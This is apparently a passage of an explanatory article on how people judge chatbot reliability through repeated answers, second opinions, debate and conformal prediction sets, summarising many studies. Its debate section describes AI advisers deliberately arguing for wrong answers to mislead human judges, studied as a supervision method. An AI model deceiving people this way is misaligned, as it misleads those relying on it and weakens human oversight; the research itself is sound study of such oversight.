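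Consistency is also harder to interpret because questions differ in difficulty. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents built on Gemini 3 Pro were right on 86.5% of the tasks they handled consistently and 41.2% of those they handled inconsistently. Among easy tasks alone, the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to about 17. So someone who already knows that a question is hard will learn less by repeating it.

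#### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with this reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points.

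Reasoning also made wrong answers much less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Someone using such a model will probably see fewer errors, but asking again will reveal a smaller share of them.

### When the majority is wrong

If a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time, taking the majority of five answers lowers the chance of being right from 45% to 41%. Taking the majority of more answers lowers it further, because voting increases the chance of ending up with the answer the model gives most often.

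*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting reduced accuracy on most GPQA Diamond problems for two small models, 56.6% of the problems for one and 65.7% for the other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues analyzed Ding's data separately in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). They found that a fixed preference for particular wrong options accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on that test.

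A general tendency to give one particular answer can have the same effect. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers was true or false. ChatGPT recognised false hypotheses only 16.4% of the time. If it leans this strongly towards "true", the majority of its ten answers would be wrong for most of the false hypotheses.

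### Questions without a single right answer

Different answers to the same question show that at least one is wrong only if they can't all be right, as with conflicting dates for an event. A request for a restaurant recommendation can have several right answers. Some questions are also ambiguous, and the model may interpret them differently each time. Yona and colleagues leave ambiguous and contested questions out of their analysis, so the AUC range above does not apply to them.

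In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and it switched between two options on almost every sample. They chose this example because the answers varied unusually widely. The variation shows that the model had no settled answer, but not that either option was factually wrong.

Agreement between answers is just as hard to interpret on such questions. A chatbot that recommends the same political policy ten times may be repeating a preference it learned in training, and the repetition adds no new argument for the policy. The reader would learn more by asking what the choice depends on.

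### How to ask again

Each new answer should come from a fresh conversation. In the same conversation, the first answer becomes part of the input for the second, so the model may repeat it. Features that carry information between conversations, such as memory, can cause the same problem. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports that answers were artificially consistent at first because memory had been left on.

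With memory off, the engineer asked four models for the total playing time in a season for each of eight sports leagues, five times per league in each of two runs. Average accuracy was closely correlated with how stable the answers were. The test was small, and part of the correlation is automatic, because one wild answer among five both lowers the average accuracy and increases the spread. Some stable answers were also wrong. One model did not find the number of games in the Finnish women's basketball league and guessed too high each time. The engineer therefore recommends first asking a simple question on the same topic, with web search off, and not relying on the model for that topic if it can't answer.

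The reader can reword the question as long as the meaning stays the same and the new version doesn't hint at an answer. "When did the service launch?" can become "What was the service's launch date?", but "It launched in 1998, didn't it?" invites agreement. If the question lists options, the reader should also reorder them. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions.

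The reader should then compare the conclusions and ignore differences in style or detail. If the chatbot searches the web, checking the links also helps, since five answers based on the same page provide only one page's worth of evidence.

#### Why "Are you sure?" is a different test

When a user writes "Are you sure?", the model responds to both its earlier answer and the hint of doubt. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), earlier research found that models often treat such a challenge as a sign of error and abandon correct answers. A changed answer may therefore show only that the model yields easily to doubt. Asking the same question in a new conversation gives no such hint, so a different answer there is better evidence that the first one was unstable.

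*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges containing no new information turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more positive about challenges when the model has space to reason before it replies, because the model may then find and correct a real error. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" should therefore judge the reasons the model gives for changing or keeping its answer, and check them elsewhere if the answer matters.

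## What people conclude from several answers to one question

A reader who sees a chatbot give two conflicting answers to a factual question has good reason to check them. But when people see the same conflicting answers, some conclude that the model knows nothing and others that it knows a great deal. Conflicting answers make people less willing to follow the AI, but there is little evidence that they help people tell whether it is right.

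### Ten answers instead of one

Swoopes and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the riddle about the elder brother, wanted to know whether seeing ten answers at once changes how much people trust a model and how human it seems. They presented the study at a workshop in May 2024 and posted the paper in March 2025.

Nearly all of the 19 participants were graduate students at the researchers' university, and most studied computer science. Each worked on one of four questions for the whole session: the riddle, who invented the lightbulb, whether (and why) Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how a senior engineer can best keep a healthy work-life balance. Participants first answered the question themselves. They then saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted. About half saw the single answer first, and the rest saw it last. After each display they filled in questionnaires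 about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

The type of display had no significant effect on any of the questionnaires, but this is only weak evidence that it makes no difference. With 19 people, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of layout. Participants who saw the single answer last had also just read 20 other answers to the same question, unlike ordinary chatbot users. And most participants already had little tendency to think of machines as human, so there was little room for a display to reduce it.

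The researchers then compared the four questions with each other and found a few differences with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. They ran many such tests, so some low values would appear by chance, and they offer these results only as hints for larger studies that may be wrong. Even so, *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that single answers foster undue trust, but the questionnaires don't support that claim.

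The experiment also does not show whether seeing ten answers improved participants' judgement. They rated general statements such as "The system performs reliably" but did not estimate how likely a particular answer was to be correct, so there is no calibration error or AUC to compare.

#### Opposite readings of the same answers

In interviews, six of the 19 participants said that one answer was not enough to judge the model's reliability or consistency. One of them had at first given the single answer more weight because there was nothing else to go on, but after seeing ten answers decided that "this one sample is useless."

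In their opening sentences, the replies to the riddle favour Keira, the wrong girl, by eight to two. But the final answer is Keira in five replies, Clarissa in four and nobody in one. Two of the five for Keira also state that her brother is younger than she is. Someone who skims the first sentences therefore sees a large majority for the wrong answer, and would have to read to the end to see the near tie and several contradictions.

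The participants who had this riddle drew different conclusions from the conflicting answers. One concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another found the variety interesting because it showed that the model could connect logical steps, though not reliably. Three came to doubt its ability to answer logical questions in general. One rated the varied replies as very lifelike, while another called the model's output "word salad."

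One participant who had the lightbulb question took differing answers as a sign of knowledge because they contained more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not." Another, who had the work-life question, thought variety made the model seem more human, since a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the wording.

Some of these readings suit the question better than others. Conflicting solutions to the riddle can't all be right, but ten different accounts of the lightbulb's history can all be true. Still, a large number of different claims about the lightbulb isn't evidence that any particular one is true.

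Participants given the Jupiter question saw the same main answer every time, though the reasons varied. One said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought ten matching answers meant that the model was drawing on a reliable source or database. The answer was right (Jupiter is denser), but a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one, as it does with their own riddle.

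Several answers also let readers choose the one they like. One participant in the work-life group trusted a set of answers more than a single one because it always contained something they approved of. Choosing this way does little harm with advice, where several suggestions can be good, but with a factual question it lets people pick the answer they already believed. Someone who first guessed either Keira or Clarissa could find plenty of support in the ten replies.

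### Reading load and highlighting

The ten replies to the riddle total about 500 words. Participants had up to two minutes to read a single answer and up to four minutes to read ten without highlighting, which is twice the time for roughly ten times the text. They did not report a significantly higher workload when reading ten. Swoopes and colleagues argue that nobody can read ten answers properly with the effort of reading one. Either participants skimmed, or the study was too small to detect a difference in workload.

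The highlighting was supposed to reduce this load. It uses Positional Diction Clustering, which Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*. The software compares every pair of sentences and scores how many words they share, relative to their combined length. Starting with the most similar pair, it groups sentences if their wording is similar enough and they come at about the same point in their answers. At least 70% of the sentences in a group must come from different answers. Sentences in a group get the same colour, so a reader can quickly find the matching part of each answer.

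Answers with similar wording can still disagree. "Keira has an elder brother" and "Clarissa has an elder brother" share four of their five words, and each begins a reply. The method would probably give them the same colour, even though the one word that differs is the answer. A reader who takes a shared colour to mean agreement would miss the conflict.

Another layout by Gero and colleagues deals with this better. It puts each group's sentences on separate lines and greys out any word that matches the one in the same position on the line above. In the riddle, "has an elder brother" would fade and the names would stand out. Swoopes and colleagues tested the coloured version, so their results provide little evidence about whether this layout would help.

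Gero and colleagues compared their displays with a plain list in an experiment with 24 graduate students. One task was to choose and edit one of nine versions of an email, and the other was to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They report that their displays made manageable some comparisons that participants had considered too difficult. In trial runs of the second task, some people found it exhausting and wanted to give up after about eight minutes. The experiment shows that highlighting can help people compare texts, but it didn't test whether highlighting helps them find errors, because neither task required anyone to decide whether an answer was true.

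### One, two or three passages

For *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment with far fewer answers per person. To prepare for it, they studied how a model's answers to one question differ. In September 2023, they collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They produced some pairs by asking the same question twice, some by rewording it, and some by asking whether the first answer was correct. They sorted the differences into five types, which the table illustrates with invented answers about the capital of Australia.

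| Type of inconsistency | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer and all its supporting details | One names Canberra, the other Sydney |
| Detail volume | The number of supporting details | Both name Canberra, but one gives three facts about it and the other gives one |
| Detail content | Which details support the answer | One mentions the parliament, the other the city's founding |
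| Detail expansion | How fully the answer explains a detail | Both mention the parliament, but only one describes its move to Canberra |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording | "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" |

Paraphrasing was the most common type. In this example, only a different main answer proves that something is wrong, since both answers in each of the other pairs could be entirely true. Lee and colleagues expected main answers to affect people's opinion of the AI most, so they built the experiment around conflicts between main answers.

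All 252 participants, who lived in the US or UK, were asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They could not look anything up. They first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. Correct passages named the United Kingdom, and incorrect ones named Germany. The researchers had generated the original passages with GPT-3.5 and edited them to make parallel points about British or German institutions. Additional passages with the same answer were paraphrases. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's capacity.

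Lee and colleagues tested 14 combinations and orders of right and wrong passages, with 18 people in each. This let them separate the effect of conflict between passages from some other things that change when people read more passages, such as whether a wrong passage comes first.

#### What conflicting passages changed

After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that a conflict between answers slightly lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), and slightly raised their comprehension scores, by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20).

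The drop in perceived capacity is the more convincing result because it also appears in the unadjusted averages and in separate analyses of people who read two passages and people who read three. Participants' comments explain the drop well enough. One asked how anybody could know which passage was accurate, but others thought the reasoning seemed sound even though the conclusion changed.

The improvement in comprehension is much less certain. Without the adjustment, people scored about the same with conflicting passages as with matching ones. The adjustment includes a separate term for each possible share of correct passages, and that share determines whether the passages conflict. They conflict if a third, half or two thirds are correct, and match if none or all are. The adjusted model therefore can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share of correct passages.

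The separate analysis of three passages largely avoids this problem, because it controls only for whether the majority was right. In that analysis, conflict had no clear effect on comprehension.

"Comprehension" is also a slightly misleading name. For one of the three questions, people had to give the main answer, and only the UK counted as correct. Someone who read a single wrong passage and answered "Germany" lost the point despite having understood the passage. The score therefore partly measures whether people reached the right answer, which depends on what they were given to read.

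The second question, about a supporting detail that the passages worded differently, would be a better sign of careful reading. People did somewhat better on it after a conflict, but the confidence interval only just excluded zero, and the result has the same statistical problem. Conflict had no effect on the third question, about a detail that was the same in every passage. Some participants said that the differences made them stop and think, so it is plausible that a conflict encourages closer reading, but the scores don't establish it.

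People also did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first. A page that shows several answers can therefore still give the first one more influence than the others.

#### Why two passages did better than three

Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AIs that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, two passages led to better comprehension than one, and three generally led to worse. They recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate.

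They offer two explanations for the poor results with three passages. One is that people mostly took a majority vote, so they ignored the correct passage when it was outnumbered. One participant reported feeling confident because Germany appeared in two of the three passages. The other is that people may have started to skim, because three passages of up to 180 words each could take more than two minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

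The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because adding a third passage gives the reader more to read and also guarantees a majority when there are only two possible answers. Two conflicting passages have no majority, so the reader has to find some other way to choose. The same difference might appear between two short passages and three short passages, even if reading them took no effort.

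The 90% rule also suits current chatbots poorly. Many are right more than 90% of the time on everyday questions, so they would show one answer under the rule, but the reader's difficulty is with the few wrong answers. A system could generate a second answer in the background and show it only if it conflicts with the first. This would add little reading, since GPT-5's five answers were not all the same on about 7% of the questions in the law school admission data. It would not help when the model makes the same error in both answers.

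Lee and colleagues suggest another design, in which the system generates many answers and shows a passage for each of the two most common answers. It would also need to show how often each answer came up, because a 19-to-1 split would otherwise look the same as a 10-to-10 split.

### Better judgement or more caution

The data from Lee and colleagues also show how often people switched from their first answer to the AI's. The table includes people who started with a wrong answer and saw a right one, and people who started with a right answer and saw a wrong one. Where three passages disagreed, "the AI's answer" means the answer given in most of them.

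| What people read | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three matching passages | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When people saw one passage, or passages that agreed, they adopted the AI's answer in 36 of 38 cases where it was right and 18 of 19 where it was wrong. Both rates are 95%, so people showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the passages disagreed, both rates fell by about a quarter.

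The two rates fell by nearly the same amount, which looks like general caution, since better judgement would have lowered the second much more than the first. On the measures that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju use, a split raised relative self-reliance from 5% to 31%, an improvement, but lowered relative AI reliance from 95% to 71%. Of the 54 people in the last row, five kept a right answer by resisting the majority and 11 missed one by doing so.

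The 16 people in the bottom right cell had started with the correct answer, and one of the three passages supported it, but 11 of them still switched to Germany.

The overall drop in switching is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the groups are too small to rule out some improvement in judgement. If the experiment were repeated with many more people, the gap between 71% and 69% could easily be 20 percentage points or more in either direction. If two of the 11 had kept their answers, the second rate would have been 56%. The groups also differ, since those who knew the right answer at the start probably knew more about the subject.

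Participants' comments fit the idea of general caution. Once they had noticed a conflict, some chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that matched what they already believed. People use the same cues to judge a single answer, and the cues are no more reliable when there are two. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that people are sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent, but less so to whether they are correct.

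#### How caution could still be useful

The experiment leaves out one potential benefit of showing several answers. The researchers made passages conflict as often when the majority was wrong as when it was right. With a real model, conflicts are more common when the model is wrong, so people who become cautious whenever they see a conflict will be cautious roughly when they should be, even if they can't judge the passages themselves.

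Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions three times each, and its majority answer is right for 900 of them. Its answers conflict on 90 of the 900 questions it gets right and on 40 of the 100 it gets wrong. Suppose also that, as in the experiment, readers accept the chatbot's answer 95% of the time when its answers match and 70% of the time when they conflict. They would then accept 92.5% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. If they saw only one answer to each question, they would accept 95% of both the right and the wrong answers.

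That is a modest gain in telling right answers from wrong ones, and rejecting answers is a wasteful way to use it. Compared with seeing single answers, readers would reject about 22 more right answers and ten more wrong ones. They would do much better to treat conflicting answers as a reason to check. Of the 130 questions with conflicting answers, 40 (31%) have a wrong majority, compared with 10% of all questions, so looking up the answers to those 130 would catch 40 of the 100 errors.

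The participants in this experiment weren't allowed to look them up, so it doesn't show whether people would. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, people who noticed inconsistencies often asked ChatGPT follow-up questions to resolve them. That is sensible, but follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate in that small study. It would be better to check an outside source.

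A newer experiment with several AI advisers had similar results. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from separate prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, on tasks such as predicting a person's income from a short profile. People made more accurate decisions with a panel of three than with a single adviser, but a panel of five was no better than three. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting program reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

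The results are not directly comparable because Tsuchiya and Baba chose programs that often made different predictions. Repeated answers from one language model are more likely to share a mistake, so agreement between them deserves less weight than agreement between those programs.

Lee and colleagues could not measure whether matching answers increase reliance, because people already adopted a single answer in 14 of 15 cases, which left almost no room for an increase. The question matters more now that models usually give the same answer when asked again, since the comments about Jupiter suggest that some people would take matching answers as a reason to stop checking.

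### Comparing dozens of answers

Researchers and developers often need to compare more answers than anyone would read for an everyday question. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. These researchers often read five to ten answers, usually in plain text files or programming notebooks, to get a sense of how a model behaves. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to look for rare behaviour.

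After these interviews, Reif and colleagues finished building GROVE, a tool that draws many answers as one graph. Each answer has its own line, which runs from left to right through its words. The lines run together where answers share words and branch where they differ. GROVE keeps each line continuous because a simple network of words could join the beginning of one answer to the end of another, making a sentence the model never wrote. It also shows the full texts in a list.

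In three online experiments, Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list. Participants acted as game designers checking a model's descriptions of monsters and places. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph at deciding which of two sets of answers was more varied. With the list, they were about six points more accurate on questions about one set of 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often, and ten points more accurate on differences between two sets of 20.

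The second of these results is the least reliable, because the analysis left out the 18 of 44 participants who had not completed the task with both displays. But the overall pattern makes sense, because a graph shows at a glance whether answers vary, while a list is better for seeing their exact content. Participants complained that the graph was dense and hard to follow, and that the list made them scroll and remember what they had read 20 lines earlier. Most (80%) liked the idea of combining the two.

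For a factual question, a reader has to notice that the answers differ, then find out whether the difference is in the main answer or only in the wording. GROVE could hide some important differences because it merges words with similar meanings as well as identical ones, though users can adjust how similar the words must be. None of the experiments tested whether GROVE's graph helps people recognise a false answer.

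Agreement between answers can mislead when a question has many correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess answered Zeus every time, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed. Any other Greek god would have been just as correct, but the model had a strong tendency to answer Zeus. Someone who saw those answers might mistake that tendency for certainty.

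### Chatbots that offered several drafts

Google launched Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in March 2023 with a feature that showed users several answers to one question. Hsiao and Collins explained in the launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), that users would often get a few drafts so that they could choose "the best starting point." Bard displayed a main reply, and a button labelled "view other drafts" opened three responses to the same prompt, according to 9to5Google's *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts* (2023).

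The drafts were for writing and brainstorming, not for checking facts. A month after the launch, Google made them more distinct from one another, saying this would help people with their "creative explorations" (*Release updates*, 2025). More variety is useful to someone who wants ideas for a story, but it can make the drafts worse evidence of reliability, because a reader can no longer tell how often the model would have contradicted itself without the change.

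In September 2023, Google also began occasionally showing Bard users two drafts side by side and asking which they preferred. It used their choices to improve the chatbot. Like other training on human approval, this rewards the more accurate draft only if users can tell which one it is.

Google added a separate fact-checking feature that same month. A button marked "G" highlighted statements in Bard's reply that the software could evaluate, and users could click them to see related content from Google Search. The feature compared the reply with web pages, not with Bard's other drafts.

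## Second opinions, opposing arguments and sets of possible answers

Several drafts from one chatbot can all contain the same mistake, so a reader may learn more from an adviser that makes different mistakes. This could be another person or model that gives a second opinion, or an AI that argues for the opposite answer. A system can also replace its single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the right one, say, 90% of the time. In experiments, each of these aids has helped people resist wrong answers in some conditions, but each can also lead people away from right answers, which matters more when the AI is more accurate.

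### A second opinion beside the AI's

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each participant saw the same 20 reviews, with verdicts from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the verdict of a crowd worker who had judged the reviews without the AI's help. Neither verdict came with reasons.

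The researchers used three groups of workers, who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% and 30% of the time. Second opinions from each group made participants follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. With second opinions from the group that agreed most, participants accepted 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but rejected 6 points more of its right ones. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

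Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, a second opinion lowers people's accuracy if the AI is right more than about 66% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about 5 percentage points. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a good second adviser would seldom contradict such an accurate AI.

The second opinions in this experiment were often wrong. Each review had only two possible verdicts, so the agreement rates imply that the three groups of workers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time. The group that disagreed with the AI most often was right only 42% of the time, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an adviser who often disagrees and is usually right.

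When the best workers contradicted the AI, it was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 25% overall, so those reviews were worth rereading. But few participants can have read the reviews closely at all. The median participant finished the whole task in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a shortcut for estimating the AI's accuracy, and the timing fits that explanation.

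In the second experiment, with 516 people, telling some participants that the second opinion came from another AI made no significant difference. However, the opinions still came from the crowd workers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. People might respond differently to the pattern of errors a real second model makes.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion, but only about a third of them ever did. The most promising result comes from 31 people who requested opinions from the workers who agreed most with the AI. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar participants who couldn't request an opinion, and did not reject significantly more right ones. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one because these people chose to ask for help. They also requested opinions almost as often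 when the AI was right (47% of the time) as when it was wrong (51%), so they were not good at recognizing when they needed one.

### When two models make the same mistake

Some people get a second opinion on a chatbot's answer by asking another chatbot. Participants interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) did this to confirm key claims, although it was one of the least common ways to check an answer in the YouGov survey. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they often make the same mistakes.

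Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models were more likely to share their errors.

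Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. The table compares the results when their errors are independent and when they overlap. In the overlapping case, both models are wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree and are right | 81% of questions | 85% |
| The models agree and are wrong | 0.3% | 3% |
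| The models disagree | 18.7% | 12% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | 97% | 70% |

When two models' errors overlap, agreement between them still lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 3.4%, but a reader who assumed the errors were independent would expect 0.4%. Whether the errors overlap or are independent, the models disagree on most of the first model's mistakes.

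Choosing a model from a different company may not help much. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. Some of the remaining overlap may come from the tests. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains an error, two good models can both be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

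Asking a second model to mark the first one's work has the same weakness. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark other models, the results tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers that matched the marker's own counted as correct. It is therefore better to ask the second chatbot the original question without showing it the first reply, then compare the two. Accidental matches are less likely in free text than in a multiple-choice test, since there are many more ways to be wrong, but two models can still have learned the same popular misconception.

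### Hearing both sides

A person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer has heard only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this with "consultancy," in which a single adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

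Two of the main experiments asked judges questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Advisers could read the stories and show the judges short quotations, which the software verified. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested human advisers and GPT-4, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the later GPT-4 Turbo.

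Two other experiments used real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about unfamiliar science and technology. All four experiments offered two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

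| Experiment | Advisers | Judges correct with one adviser | Judges correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Debate helped most clearly when human advisers or GPT-4 Turbo argued about a text the judge couldn't see. An opponent who has read the text can quote the passage that a dishonest adviser leaves out. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 52% of judges' mistakes with a single human adviser involved failing to get key evidence from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. The closest everyday case is someone asking a chatbot about a long report that only the chatbot has read.

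With GPT-4, debate made no significant difference, partly because the model was bad at defending false answers. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Debate may make a difference with more persuasive models. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were. This may not hold for human judges.

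In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also worked better than a single adviser, but mainly for participants with mainstream views about the disease. They were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The newest result, from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, is less certain than it looks. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, with a single adviser. The debate group started so far below 50% that its accuracy would probably have risen even if the judges had guessed the second time. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and 58% is not reliably better than guessing.

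Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier null results. Short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked access to some of the information, and debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when debaters knew no more than the judge.

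#### When the single adviser is usually right

The single advisers in these experiments were wrong far more often than current chatbots usually are. In the COVID-19 data, participants ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of sessions where it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would reach the right answer 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. On these figures, a single adviser does better than a debate once it is right more than about 70% of the time.

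In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case. They told 192 people that an AI was usually right, then gave them each four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four. All participants could question the AI freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

The arguments had no significant overall benefit. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, and the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, because they made people less willing to move towards its answer. But people who read them gave slightly less accurate probability estimates overall.

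Anyone can ask a chatbot for the best case for each of two answers. This may uncover evidence that the first reply left out, which the reader can then look up. But a debate gives both sides equal space even if the model assigns one of them a much higher probability. It also assumes that one of the two answers is right. This was always true in the experiments, but both answers to an ordinary question may be wrong.

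### Sets that usually contain the right answer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. The developer chooses how often the set must include the correct answer. The set is small when the model gives one answer most of the probability, and larger when the probability is spread across several.

Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The developer takes 19 multiple-choice questions with known answers and notes the probability that the model gives to each right answer. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a score, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 18th as the cut-off, q. In general, the cut-off is the score at position

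k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of questions, α is the allowed error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. In this case, 20 × 0.9 = 18. For a new question x, the set contains every answer y that satisfies

1 − p(y | x) ≤ q

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the 18th score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

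| Question | A | B | C | D | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | A |
| Second | 48% | 30% | 17% | 5% | A, B, C |

The method works because the new question comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. Its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the right answer is in the set at least 18/20, or 90%, of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor ones lead to larger sets.

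The 90% is an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97% of the time, the sets for the hard ones need to contain it only 62% of the time. A reader who sees a long set therefore can't assume it has a 90% chance of including the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that there is no single best way to use a set. The set alone doesn't show which of its answers is most likely.

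#### Do sets help people?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels. Participants received no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. After each response, they learned the right answer.

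People were more accurate on all three tasks when they saw conformal sets than when they always saw the top three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with the top three. The benefit was greatest when the set contained only one answer.

The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether a set of answers is better than the usual single answer. On two of the three tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the top answer. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67% of the time.

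In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 participants each label 16 images with either no help, the model's top answer and its probability, the top ten answers with probabilities, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, participants shown sets were no more accurate than those shown the other AI displays, and were sometimes less accurate. On images the researchers had deliberately degraded with blur, snow or frost, sets gave some advantage, especially when the sets were small.

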